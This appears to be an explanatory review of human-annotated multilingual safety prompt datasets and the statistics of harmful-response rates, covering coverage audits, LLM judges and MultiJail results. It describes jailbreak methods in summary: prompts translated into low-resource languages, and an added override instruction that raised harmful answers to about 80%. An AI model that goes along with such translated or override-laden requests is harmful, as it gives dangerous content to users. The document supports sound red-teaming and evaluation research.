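# Limited diversity in human-annotated safety prompt datasets and the assessment of AI models' safety worldwide

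## What a safety prompt set measures

A safety prompt set is a collection of requests that testers send to a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to see whether it gives harmful answers. One prompt might ask for help with a scam, another for a private person's home address. Testers divide the number of harmful answers by the number of prompts to get the harmful-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. Developers publish such figures when they release a model, and Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence.

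People use AI models in many languages and for nearly every purpose, but safety prompt sets are much narrower. Most are in English, hardly any cover dialects, and their subjects tend to reflect their writers' concerns. Researchers often trust sets that people wrote, translated or checked more than machine-generated ones. They may be right about quality, but human work does not by itself make a set varied. How well a low rate of unsafe responses on such a test predicts safety for a user in Dhaka or Lagos depends on exactly what the rate measures.

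### From risk type to score

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of a safety test, the MLCommons benchmark. MLCommons is a nonprofit that develops standard tests for AI systems.

The prompt set's designers first chose twelve risk types, the kinds of harm a prompt can ask for, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and defamation. They then defined the limits of an acceptable answer for each. An answer may describe a violent crime, but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. These definitions determine what the final score means, sometimes in unexpected ways. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, the people labelling answers look only for a disclaimer and do not check whether the advice is true, so a wrong answer about a medicine passes if it suggests seeing a doctor.

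MLCommons paid three suppliers to produce two new sets of 12,000 prompts, each with 1,000 prompts per risk type. Developers can practise on one set, while the other stays confidential so that nobody can tune a model to it. Half the prompts imitate a user who asks outright, and half imitate a user who knows enough about safeguards to offer an excuse. Most sets are made more simply. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review of open safety datasets, found that researchers commonly write the prompts themselves, fill in templates, have a language model generate them, or borrow from older sets, and that prompts from natural conversations are rare.

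Testers send each prompt to the model and store its answer. In AILuminate, each exchange is one prompt and one reply. Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Some testers therefore send each prompt several times. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers to every prompt.

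Someone then has to label the answers. Having people read 12,000 answers for every model is slow and expensive, so most testers now use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers as harmful or acceptable. AILuminate uses several judges together, and people rate a small share of the answers as a check. Zhang and colleagues used a single judge, GPT-5.2, and compared it with two human raters on 300 answers. The judge and the raters agreed on whether an answer was safe or unsafe 93 to 97% of the time. Native speakers read the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, but the raters relied on Google Translate for the other foreign languages.

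Labels can also mislead when a model has a poor grasp of a language. The model may give an irrelevant or incoherent answer, which many labelling schemes count as harmless even though the model did not refuse the request. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint government exercise, lists such answers among the obstacles to testing safety. A low harmful-response rate in a poorly supported language can therefore be a sign of weak language skills.

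The last step is to divide the number of harmful answers by the number of prompts, so 240 harmful answers to 12,000 prompts make a rate of 2%. The rate accurately describes the answers to those 12,000 prompts, but it can mislead readers who apply it more widely. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. It warns that evaluators may fail to say which they mean. A claim about safety worldwide goes beyond even generalized accuracy, because many of the world's requests are not similar to the ones on the list.

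### What people did when a set is "manually annotated"

The phrase "manually annotated" covers three different jobs, and each adds a different sort of variety.

People write some safety prompts from scratch. A native-authored prompt is one that a native speaker writes in the tested language, and it can include things an outsider would probably not think of: a local insult, a form of fraud that works through one country's payment app, or a rumour about a particular minority. Researchers call these local harms, because recognising them takes knowledge of a place, culture or history, and distinguish them from global harms, which people recognise everywhere. Writing from scratch can in principle supply any kind of diversity, but the result depends on the writers. A dozen graduates from one capital city will probably write in the standard language about their own concerns. Native-authored sets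 also make languages harder to compare, because the Hindi and French prompts are different, and one set may be harder to refuse.

Other sets are human-translated, meaning that people took prompts written in one language, usually English, and translated them into others. This produces matched prompts, so a tester can check whether the same request gets a different answer in Thai, but it adds no new subjects or risk types. Translated benchmarks "inherit the harm structure of their English source" (*XL-SafetyBench*, 2026). For example, a prompt about forging an American cheque is still about an American cheque when translated into Swahili. The government testers had a smaller version of this problem when English names were left in translated prompts, which mixed the languages. They concluded that someone should ideally rewrite each prompt to suit the local culture, though it would still be difficult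 to make prompts equivalent across languages. Human and machine translation can also overlap. MLCommons let its suppliers build French, Hindi and Chinese sets from machine translations that people revised.

Finally, people may only have labelled or selected prompts or answers that came from somewhere else, possibly from a language model. They mark each one as harmful or harmless and throw out the poor ones. This can make a set more accurate, and labellers from different places can also bring in different views of what counts as harm, which is itself a kind of diversity. But labellers add no prompts. If no prompt in the pool is about landlords who turn away tenants because of their religion, none in the final set will be, however many people did the labelling.

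### Shares, rates and the missing stratum

Four kinds of diversity in a prompt set matter for a claim about safety worldwide: language, dialect, content domain and risk type. Dialects are varieties within a language, and a set can cover "Arabic" without a sentence of Moroccan or Gulf Arabic. Content domain is the subject or setting of a request, such as medicine, housing or elections. Risk type is the intended harm, such as fraud. Fraud can occur in housing or in medicine, so a set with many fraud prompts may have none about rent.

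The axes multiply. Ten languages with three dialects each, eight domains and twelve risk types make 2,880 combinations, and 12,000 prompts spread evenly over them come to about four apiece. No set fills such a grid, so every set gives some slices of use more room than others and leaves some empty. Call each slice a stratum. If stratum g makes up a share w_g of use, and the model's harmful-response rate there is r_g, the worldwide rate is the weighted average

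R = Σ w_g r_g

A test does not know the shares of use. It averages with the shares of the dataset, p_g, and its result is off by

Σ (p_g − w_g) r_g

even if every single answer has the right label. The error disappears if the dataset has the same make-up as real use, or if the model is equally safe everywhere. It grows when the set is thin exactly where the model is weak.

An invented example with three strata shows how large the error can get.

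| Stratum | Share of use (w) | Share of the set (p) | Harmful-response rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 50% | 90% | 2% |
| Language B | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| Language C | 20% | 0% | 15% |

The true rate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.8%. A tester using this set would report 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4%, less than half the true rate.

Suppose the tester reweights languages A and B by their real shares. That gives 1.0 + 1.8 = 2.8 percentage points, plus one fifth of the rate in language C. Nobody has tested language C, so the data are consistent with any rate there from 0 to 100%, and with a worldwide rate anywhere from 2.8% to 22.8%. To narrow the range, the tester needs information from outside the data. For example, good reason to believe that the rate in C is at most 20% would lower the upper end to 6.8%. Kaur states the general rule that a clean result on the test prompts puts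 no upper limit on the rate in deployment without an assumption that links the two.

Kaur also tried to measure how much benchmark prompts differ from real queries. Using two common measures of text similarity, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used safety sets, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Some difference is expected, because the collection samples ordinary use and harmful prompts should look different from ordinary requests. But the comparison also points to a problem with the weights. If r_g is the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests, then w_g should strictly be the stratum's share of *harmful requests*, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic from which to calculate that share. Shares of speakers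 or of ordinary chats can be used instead, but they may be poor substitutes.

Some prompt sets are not designed to match how often each risk comes up in real use. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts for each risk type because its designers wanted an even spread, though people are unlikely to ask about defamation exactly as often as about self-harm. This is a sensible way to get a decent estimate for every risk type, but the plain average over all prompts does not estimate how often users get a harmful answer.

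### Why more prompts need not help

The usual remedy for a shaky number is a larger sample. Here it can fail for two separate reasons.

Adding more prompts does not correct the wrong mix. With 1,000 independent prompts, the tester in the example would report 2.4%, give or take about one percentage point. With 100,000 prompts in the same 90/10/0 split, the margin would shrink to about a tenth of a point. The result would look much more certain, but the true rate would still be 5.8%.

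The other reason is repetition. Authors often make prompts in families, by rewording one idea or filling one template with different nouns, and a model that refuses one member of a family will tend to refuse the rest. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n prompts come in clusters of m, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same cluster, the set is worth about

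n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. With ρ at 0 the near-variants behave like unrelated prompts and nothing is lost. With ρ at 1 every cluster counts as a single prompt. Take 1,000 prompts in clusters of 10 with a correlation of 0.5: they are worth 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. If the authors now double the set by adding ten more variants to each cluster, they get 2,000 prompts worth about 190. However many variants they add, they will never get past 200. A hundred prompts on new subjects would have helped far more.

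*Intent Laundering* (2026), an audit of safety datasets, found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-identical to another at a strict similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in a same-sized sample of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Textual similarity differs from ρ, which concerns the model's answers, but prompts this similar are unlikely to give independent results.

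Translating prompts also creates clusters. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined MGSM, a mathematics test that puts 250 problems into ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. A model's results on translations of the same problem tend to agree, and allowing for this made the standard error (the usual measure of how far chance could have moved a score) 1.88 times as large. By the formula above, the 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 independent ones. The figure may not carry over to safety prompts, but any translated prompt set has the same structure. The correlation is useful for comparisons. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because the effect of chance in the choice of questions then largely cancels out. The same reasoning favours using matched translations to compare two languages.

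Small effective samples matter most when a test finds no harmful answers. If 182 independent prompts are spread evenly over five languages, each language gets about 36. If the model gives no harmful answers in one language, its true rate there could still be about 8%, since a model with that rate would give no harmful answers to 36 prompts about one time in twenty. After zero failures, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts. Kaur gives an upper limit of 0.57% for 520 independent prompts with no failures. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into these formulas is only a rough guide, and recommends publishing the exact limit for the actual number of prompts alongside a second limit from a model of the clustering.

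### The average user and the worst-served group

Even a perfect estimate of R, the average weighted by use, would only help someone who wants to know how many harmful answers a model gives in total. A speaker of language C in the example needs the 15% figure rather than the 5.8% average, and so does a health ministry deciding whether to offer the model to people who speak that language.

The choice of summary statistic also affects which problems developers fix. A developer could lower the worldwide average from 5.8% to 4.8% by cutting the harmful-response rate in language A from 2% to zero, or by cutting the rate in language C from 15% to 10%. Only the second change helps the worst-served group, whose harmful responses fall by a third. Very small languages barely affect the average. For example, a language with 0.1% of use and a harmful-response rate of 40% adds 0.04 percentage points.

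One reason not to always report the worst group's rate is that it is much harder to measure than the average, because it is estimated from that group's prompts alone. If a tester measures fifty languages with 36 prompts each, the language with the highest observed rate will rank first partly by chance, so that rate tends to be too high. An untested stratum also adds even more uncertainty to the worst rate than to the average. In the example, the worst rate could be anything from 6%, the figure for language B, to 100%. The practical solution is disaggregated reporting, in which testers publish the rate for each stratum and the number of prompts behind it. Readers can then calculate whichever summary they need and see which strata are missing.

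### When two rates can be compared

Much of the debate about AI safety worldwide consists of comparisons between models or between languages, such as English and Bengali. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws on the social sciences, where researchers have long studied things that can't be measured directly, such as democracy. It gives two conditions that are together sufficient for such comparisons to be meaningful.

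One requirement for comparing harmful-response rates is what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Each rate estimates an underlying quantity, and it must make sense to compare those quantities. To define such a quantity, a tester has to specify what counts as a harmful answer, what distribution of requests the prompts come from, under what conditions the test runs, and how results for single answers are combined into a result for a prompt. The way results are combined can affect the rate more than everything else. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method of provoking harmful answers scored 89% and another scored 31%. For the higher score, the researchers had drawn 392 answers per prompt and judged the most promising; for the lower one, they had drawn a single answer. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each try has a 98%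 chance of at least one in 392 tries. The two scores measured different things, so no statistical test on them could show which method works better.

The other condition is measurement validity, which means the rates have to be sound measurements of the quantities they stand for. The choice of prompts can make them unsound. In one set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions such as how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model may answer without breaking any reasonable rule. Of the ten prompts in the set's political category, they judged one a clear violation of the relevant policy, seven borderline and two plainly harmless. A model that answers all ten gets a very bad score despite having done little wrong. This problem could get worse across cultures, since what is borderline in one country may be routine in another.

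Judges can spoil it as well. Let α be the true harmful-response rate. If the judge catches a share TPR of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the rate it produces will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet its labels put the harmful rate at 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This can happen when the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system. For example, it would produce these rates if it caught 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flagged 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

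The same algebra applies when the two "systems" are one model in two languages, and false alarms distort the results more when harm is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time in both English and Bengali. The judge catches 90% of them in both languages, but wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in English and 5% in Bengali. The test would show 2.8% for English and 6.7% for Bengali, and the gap would come entirely from the judge's errors. Zhang and colleagues, who cite the argument about comparisons, add that a single rate also mixes the model's caution with the difficulty of the prompts, the language and any translation errors. They separate these using item response theory, a technique from exam design.

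Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, choose quantities that can sensibly be compared, check that a model would do harm by complying with the prompts, and report the judge's errors separately for each system. A worldwide comparison would also have to report them separately for each language. Testers can then use those error rates to work back through the formula and recover the 2% in both languages. Measuring the error rates requires people who can read the answers in every language tested.

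## What audits of safety datasets found

Since 2024, several research groups have recorded the languages, writers, text origins and harms covered in published safety datasets. Their audits roughly show the dataset shares, p_g, in the weighted average and the strata that no dataset covers.

Röttger and colleagues made the broadest count of datasets. In January 2024 they posted a list of 44 open datasets online and asked other researchers what was missing, which added 51 more. They then followed references from paper to paper until they had 144, all published between June 2018 and December 2024. A keyword search would have missed many of these, because relevant papers often don't mention "safety". The reviewers also defined safety broadly, so the collection includes much besides harmful requests. For example, 33 of the datasets test for social bias.

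Of the 144 datasets, 113 are entirely in English, ten are entirely in Chinese, and Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and Swedish have one each. The other 16 combine English with at least one other language. One dataset covers 106 languages because its makers machine-translated English test cases. The remaining 143 together cover 31 languages.

Seventy of the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. The smallest consists of 40 prompts written by its authors. Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI each had an author on 15 of the datasets, and 16 of the 20 most prolific organisations are American. Human-written prompts therefore often come from a small number of academics in the United States.

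### Reuse and a small circle of authors

Researchers published 43 of the datasets in 2023 and 59 in 2024, but this increase may overstate how quickly the field is filling its gaps. Of the 59 datasets, 34 took some or all of their data from older ones, compared with 10 of the 43 a year earlier. Röttger and colleagues see this as a sign of growing maturity. That view is reasonable, since reuse makes results easier to compare and spares researchers from rewriting prompts that already work.

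However, reused prompts do not add coverage. Two sets of 1,000 prompts that share 500 contain only 1,500 different prompts, and a model that does well on the first set is more likely to do well on the second because of the overlap.

In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 25 "slices", each one language within one resource, in Hausa, Swahili and French. The Swahili part of AfriHate, a collection of hateful and abusive posts in African languages, relabels tweets from three older collections. A separate dataset on political hate speech merges the same three collections into 101,014 items. The same pool of tweets appears in four nominally separate datasets, and counting the merged one as new would roughly quadruple the apparent amount of Swahili data. In French, several benchmarks translate prompts from a shared English pool, so their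 results agree partly because they share prompts.

A small group of authors could narrow a field even without copying, because people who have read the same papers and live under the same laws will probably think of similar harms. This is an inference, since Röttger and colleagues counted authors' affiliations but did not measure how much the subjects of their prompts overlap.

### The languages that researchers study

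In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) counted research papers instead of datasets. They searched for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety" in the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. They found nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and discarded 28% as irrelevant. They sorted the rest by hand, and pairs of annotators had high agreement on samples of 20 papers.

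| Year | English only | Other languages, alone or with English | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap, which grew in absolute terms from 5 papers to 83. But the English-only share barely changed between 2023 and 2024, and the earlier percentages are based on very few papers. Research on other languages seems to be growing about as fast as research on English, from a much lower base.

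Even Chinese, the second most studied language, appears about a tenth as often as English. Smaller languages tend to appear only in papers that cover many languages, which leaves little room to examine any of them closely. Afrikaans, for instance, appears in a single paper alongside about 30 other languages. Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) don't name the language they studied, while all papers that cover other languages do, so readers can easily mistake a result about English for a result about language models in general.

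The search method may exaggerate the imbalance somewhat. It would miss a paper on Hausa hate speech whose abstract never uses the word "safe", and much of the African-language work is on hate speech. But Yong and colleagues chose these conferences because they believed them to be the most linguistically diverse in the field, so a count elsewhere might show a greater imbalance.

Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, found 43 studies of safety in languages other than English by combining a Google Scholar search, an AI search tool and the references of Röttger and colleagues' review. The datasets in these studies cover 111 languages, but 89.7% of the datasets include at least one language from the group with the most digital resources, and only 7.7% include one from the group with the fewest. Chinese appears 22 times, French 19 and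 Italian 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear once each.

The survey by Krasnodębska and colleagues doesn't measure how well these datasets cover dialects. Many papers do not specify the language variety, so the researchers counted Brazilian and European Portuguese as one language and did the same with regional varieties of English. They also report that benchmarks often lack diversity, "even manually annotated prompts", but they cite only one study for the point about manual annotation. Their own counts support the narrower conclusion that the same well-resourced languages keep coming up.

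In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers selected from about 1,500. They found that African languages had fewer safety benchmarks than those of other multilingual regions, and that translation was still the main way of making datasets. They criticize earlier reviews, including the one by Yong and colleagues, for grouping African languages into a general "low-resource" category and following no formal review protocol. Their own review is limited to studies published in English.

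### Scoring how benchmarks are built

A count of languages includes Bengali whether Bengali speakers wrote the dataset about their own lives or someone machine-translated it from English. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) tried to capture this difference in a review of 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. Of these, 27 test safety, and the other 10 test general abilities, such as answering questions, for comparison.

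Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 general benchmarks. Researchers evidently know how to collect data in these languages but have rarely done so for safety. Low-resource languages can also be widely spoken; Bengali, which is usually counted as one, has about 230 million native speakers.

Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions. The last column gives the average for the 27 safety benchmarks.

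| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native data | Mostly translated | Native text mixed with translated or synthetic text | Mostly native text | 1.07 |
| Dialect and code-switching | Standard variety only | Partial, such as one dialect or a colloquial version | A core part of the test, varied systematically | 0.44 |
| Scarce data | Assumes that data exist | Names scarcity as a limitation | Has a method for dealing with it | 1.33 |
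| Cultural adaptation | Translated Western content | Adapted afterwards | Local design from the start | 0.96 |
| Local harm categories | Western list for everyone | Western list with local additions | Categories derived locally | 0.81 |
| Community validation | None | Some review by native speakers | Community takes part throughout | 0.78 |
| Disaggregated results | Overall scores only | Some results by language | Full results by language, with analysis | 1.44 |
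| Over-refusal | Ignored | Discussed but not measured | Measured on harmless prompts | 0.93 |
| Operational use | Academic only | Some connection to deployed systems | In use in a live system | 0.78 |

Totals ranged from 3 to 14 out of a possible 18. RTP-LX, a toxicity test in 28 languages, and RabakBench, from Singapore, scored highest. SALAD-Bench, an English-only set included for reference, scored lowest. Mustafa and Wu did not intend the totals as a ranking, and they would make a poor one because datasets with the same total can have different strengths. HASOC, a series of hate-speech tasks, and CSRT, a test of mixed-language prompts, both scored 9. HASOC got full marks for native data but none for dialect or over-refusal, while CSRT got none for native data and full marks for the other two.

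### Dialect and local harm

Dialect and code-switching had the lowest average score. Code-switching means mixing languages within a conversation or a sentence, as many people who speak Hindi and English do every day. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 scored 0, six scored 1 and three scored 2. Two of the three that scored 2 come from Singapore, whose creole, Singlish, mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Mustafa and Wu found no comparable safety benchmark for South Asia or West Africa, where people switch languages just as routinely.

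On local harm categories, 12 benchmarks scored 0, eight scored 1 and seven scored 2. PolyGuard, which applies MLCommons's list of harms to 17 languages, scored 0. So did CultureGuard, which describes its method as cultural adaptation. Mustafa and Wu found that it replaced details such as the American Social Security number with Aadhaar, India's identity number, but kept the same underlying harms. BengaliMoralBench scored 2. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote its 3,000 items, which cover topics including etiquette during power cuts and the difference between zakat, an Islamic religious duty, and voluntary charity.

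The two weaknesses tend to occur together. Ten of the 27 benchmarks score 0 on both dimensions, and only the two from Singapore score 2 on both.

Where native data exist, they are mostly about hate speech. Onuoha and colleagues, whom Mustafa mentored, sorted their datasets by six categories of harm and found native Hausa data only for hate speech and harassment. They found no native data on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) similarly notes that almost no native-speaker datasets on scams, coercion and grooming exist outside a few languages.

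### Native writing and its limits

Of the 37 benchmarks, eight contain only native-authored material, two only translated material, and two only synthetic material, while the other 25 mix methods. Translation can cause problems specific to safety research. SafetyBench first used ChatGPT to translate its questions, but ChatGPT refused some of the unsafe content and altered some of the answers. SafetyBench then switched to a commercial translation service, but still had to drop the whole category of sensitive topics because Chinese and English answers to political questions differed too much.

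Text written by native speakers is expensive to collect. AfriHate needed more than 20 institutions, and RTP-LX paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. Such text can also come mostly from one country. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 native Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

### How far two scorers agreed

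Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks. To test the scores, Wu rescored 12 of the benchmarks without seeing Mustafa's scores, working from a standard summary of the evidence in each paper. Their scores were identical in 51% of the 98 pairs and within one point of each other in 92%.

The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, two scorers differ by more than a point only if one gives 0 and the other gives 2. Two people picking scores at random, with each score equally likely, would be within a point of each other 78% of the time and match exactly 33% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a better measure of agreement, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.43, which Mustafa and Wu call moderate.

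Agreement also varied by dimension, with a kappa of 0.71 for local harm categories but only 0.21 for native data and for dialect. Some published scores for native data look odd. AraSafe and MultiJail both have a 1, though MultiJail's prompts in other languages are translations of 315 English ones. The scorers settled their 48 disagreements by going back to the papers, changed 18 of the original scores, and clarified the definitions for the dimensions with the lowest agreement. The agreement figures predate those changes.

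The low average for dialect probably holds despite possible scoring errors. Dialect would need nine more points across the 27 benchmarks to match the next-lowest dimensions, and nine wrong scores in the same direction seem unlikely, although Mustafa rounded down when a paper was unclear, which may account for a few. Small differences between individual benchmarks are much less reliable.

### Six design principles

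Based on their findings, Mustafa and Wu propose six principles for building benchmarks, three of which concern what goes into a dataset. They say each language a benchmark claims to cover should have a minimum amount of native-authored material, but they suggest no figure. Benchmark makers should also publish the proportions of native, translated and synthetic text. People who know the local context should derive the harm categories, or at least check them. Benchmarks should treat dialects and code-switching as core test conditions and report those results separately.

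Another principle is to publish results for each language by default. Yong and colleagues give an example from a test in ten languages, which scored models from 2022 and 2023 on harmlessness from 0 to 100. ChatGPT averaged 85.6 and Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82.2, but in its worst language ChatGPT scored 62.6, against 70.1 for PaLM-2. A third model, Vicuna, averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

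Mustafa and Wu also want testers to measure over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful-response rate of zero but is useless. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks measured over-refusal systematically. One of them, CSRT, tested a type of filter that blocks text a language model scores as statistically unusual. The filter blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries, which a test with only harmful prompts would have missed.

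The last principle is to test under realistic conditions. Harmful messages are a small minority on real platforms, but academic datasets often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Only one of the 27 benchmarks, S-Eval, reported use in live production.

Mustafa and Wu accept that following all six principles at once would be hard. A small team that pays native speakers to write prompts in five dialects may have no money left for trials on a live platform. The principles also come only from patterns in the 37 benchmarks, and Mustafa and Wu acknowledge that it is still unknown whether datasets that follow them predict safety in deployed systems any better.

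### Thin coverage and model behaviour

An audit of datasets can show that almost no prompts exist for a stratum, but not how often a model gives harmful answers there, because the audit does not run a model. Audits also miss the private datasets that developers use for their own tests.

Some evidence, from classifiers rather than chatbots, suggests that a language's resources only loosely predict how well AI systems perform in it. In the HASOC tasks, where researchers competed to build hate-speech detectors, the best system for Bodo, a language of north-east India, scored 0.85 on a standard accuracy measure. The best English system scored 0.81, although Bodo had the fewest resources of the four languages tested. The organisers attributed this partly to the quality of the Bodo data, whose annotators agreed with one another much more often than the English annotators did.

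Other comparisons suggest the opposite but are hard to interpret. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, a Chinese set built around Chinese values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese sets. Mustafa and Wu take this as a sign that models can pass translated tests but fail local ones. But FLAMES also uses prompts designed to be harder to refuse, so the cultural content may explain only part of the gap.

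Onuoha and colleagues come closest to linking safety data with model behaviour. They cite a 2026 study which found that commercial models now mostly refuse single harmful prompts in low-resource African languages, but still gave harmful answers in 42 to 71% of longer conversations, depending on the model and language. The only safety dataset of such conversations in Hausa or Swahili within the scope of their audit was synthetic and machine-translated. Scarce data and weak safety therefore occur together, but they do not claim that one caused the other. They do not know what data the companies used, and the companies may have neglected this kind of data because nobody had yet shown the weakness publicly. They also note that the rates for longer conversations are comparable to those in English. English has far more safety data, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

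## MultiJail: English prompts translated by people

MultiJail consists of 315 harmful English prompts, each translated into nine other languages by native speakers. When it came out in October 2023, its creators knew of no other multilingual dataset of this kind. Researchers still test models on it, and one group has since reviewed its prompts and translations in detail, so its flaws are better known than those of most human-translated datasets.

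Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, took 15 of MultiJail's English prompts from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The other 300 come from a collection of conversations, released by the AI company Anthropic, in which people tried to get harmful answers out of a model. Deng and colleagues kept only the opening sentence of each conversation they chose. Every prompt has one or more of 18 tags for its risk type, such as theft, weapons, self-harm or hate speech.

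The researchers sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use for training. A language with more than 1% of the archive counted as high-resource, and one with less than 0.1% as low-resource. They picked three high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three medium-resource languages (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The translators had to preserve the meaning of the English. Other native speakers then checked a random sample, with a target pass rate of over 97%. Counting English, the dataset has 3,150 prompts, but only 315 different requests, each written in ten languages.

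### The 2023 results

Deng and colleagues sent the prompts to two OpenAI models of the time, translated the answers into English with Google Translate, and used GPT-4 to label them. The table shows the harmful-response rates.

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Bengali alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% | 28.25% |
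| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% | 12.70% |

Given 315 prompts in English, ChatGPT gave two harmful answers and GPT-4 gave three. Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource languages.

For ChatGPT, that conclusion depends heavily on Bengali. Its rates in Swahili (7.9%) and Javanese (8.6%) were well below its rate in Thai (18.1%), and without Bengali its low-resource average would have been lower than its medium-resource average. GPT-4's results depend less on Bengali, since its average for Swahili and Javanese alone was still about twice its medium-resource average.

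The results also depended heavily on the choice of prompts. In a pilot study, Deng and colleagues used only the 15 prompts from the GPT-4 report, which OpenAI's testers had designed to get past safeguards, and machine-translated them into 30 languages. ChatGPT's harmful-response rate in low-resource languages was about 55% on these prompts, compared with 15% on the full set of 315. When every prompt in the full set included an instruction meant to override the safeguards, the rate rose to around 80%, with almost no difference between resource levels.

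Some models also had low rates of harmful answers because they could hardly use the language. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the Bengali prompts, but 41% of its Bengali answers were irrelevant or incoherent.

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a second set, XSafety, in the same month. It has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, with 200 for each of 14 safety issues. The prompts for 13 of the issues came from a Chinese dataset, and the rest came from an English one. Google Translate produced the first translations, and professional translators proofread them twice, changing 15.5% of the text in the first round and 3.4% in the second. ChatGPT responded harmfully to 1.0% of the prompts in English and an average of 15.9% in the other languages, including 37.4% in Bengali.

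Wang, Tu and colleagues had avoided Anthropic's and OpenAI's data because developers might already have trained their models on it. All of MultiJail's English prompts come from such data. If ChatGPT had seen some of these prompts in safety training but not their translations, it would look safer in English than it really was. The similar gap on XSafety suggests that such training was not the main reason for the results.

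The belief that models are less safe in languages with fewer resources became the standard account, and Lemofouet and colleagues still give it in their 2026 review. They cite another 2023 study, in which GPT-4's safeguards failed for 79% of harmful prompts translated into low-resource languages and under 15% of those translated into high-resource ones. Parts of the account still hold for some newer models. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, and got harmful answers to 95% of the Swahili prompts and 14% of the Italian ones. But Bengali (22%) and Javanese (20%) were much closer to Italian than to Swahili. After ordinary safety training in four of the languages, the model's average rate over all ten fell from 21.7% to 17.1%, but its rate in Javanese, which was not one of the four, rose from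 20% to 36%.

### What translation keeps fixed

All ten language versions of MultiJail contain the same requests, so a difference in a model's safety between Thai and Italian can't be due to the prompts covering different topics. But the translations add no risk types or content domains to the English prompts. Because there is only one version per language, the dataset also can't be used to test whether a model is less safe in a regional dialect or when users mix two languages in a sentence. The translations also keep the American references in the English prompts. Some prompts mention the FBI or the US Social Security number, and one asks for the address of a named partner in an American investment firm.

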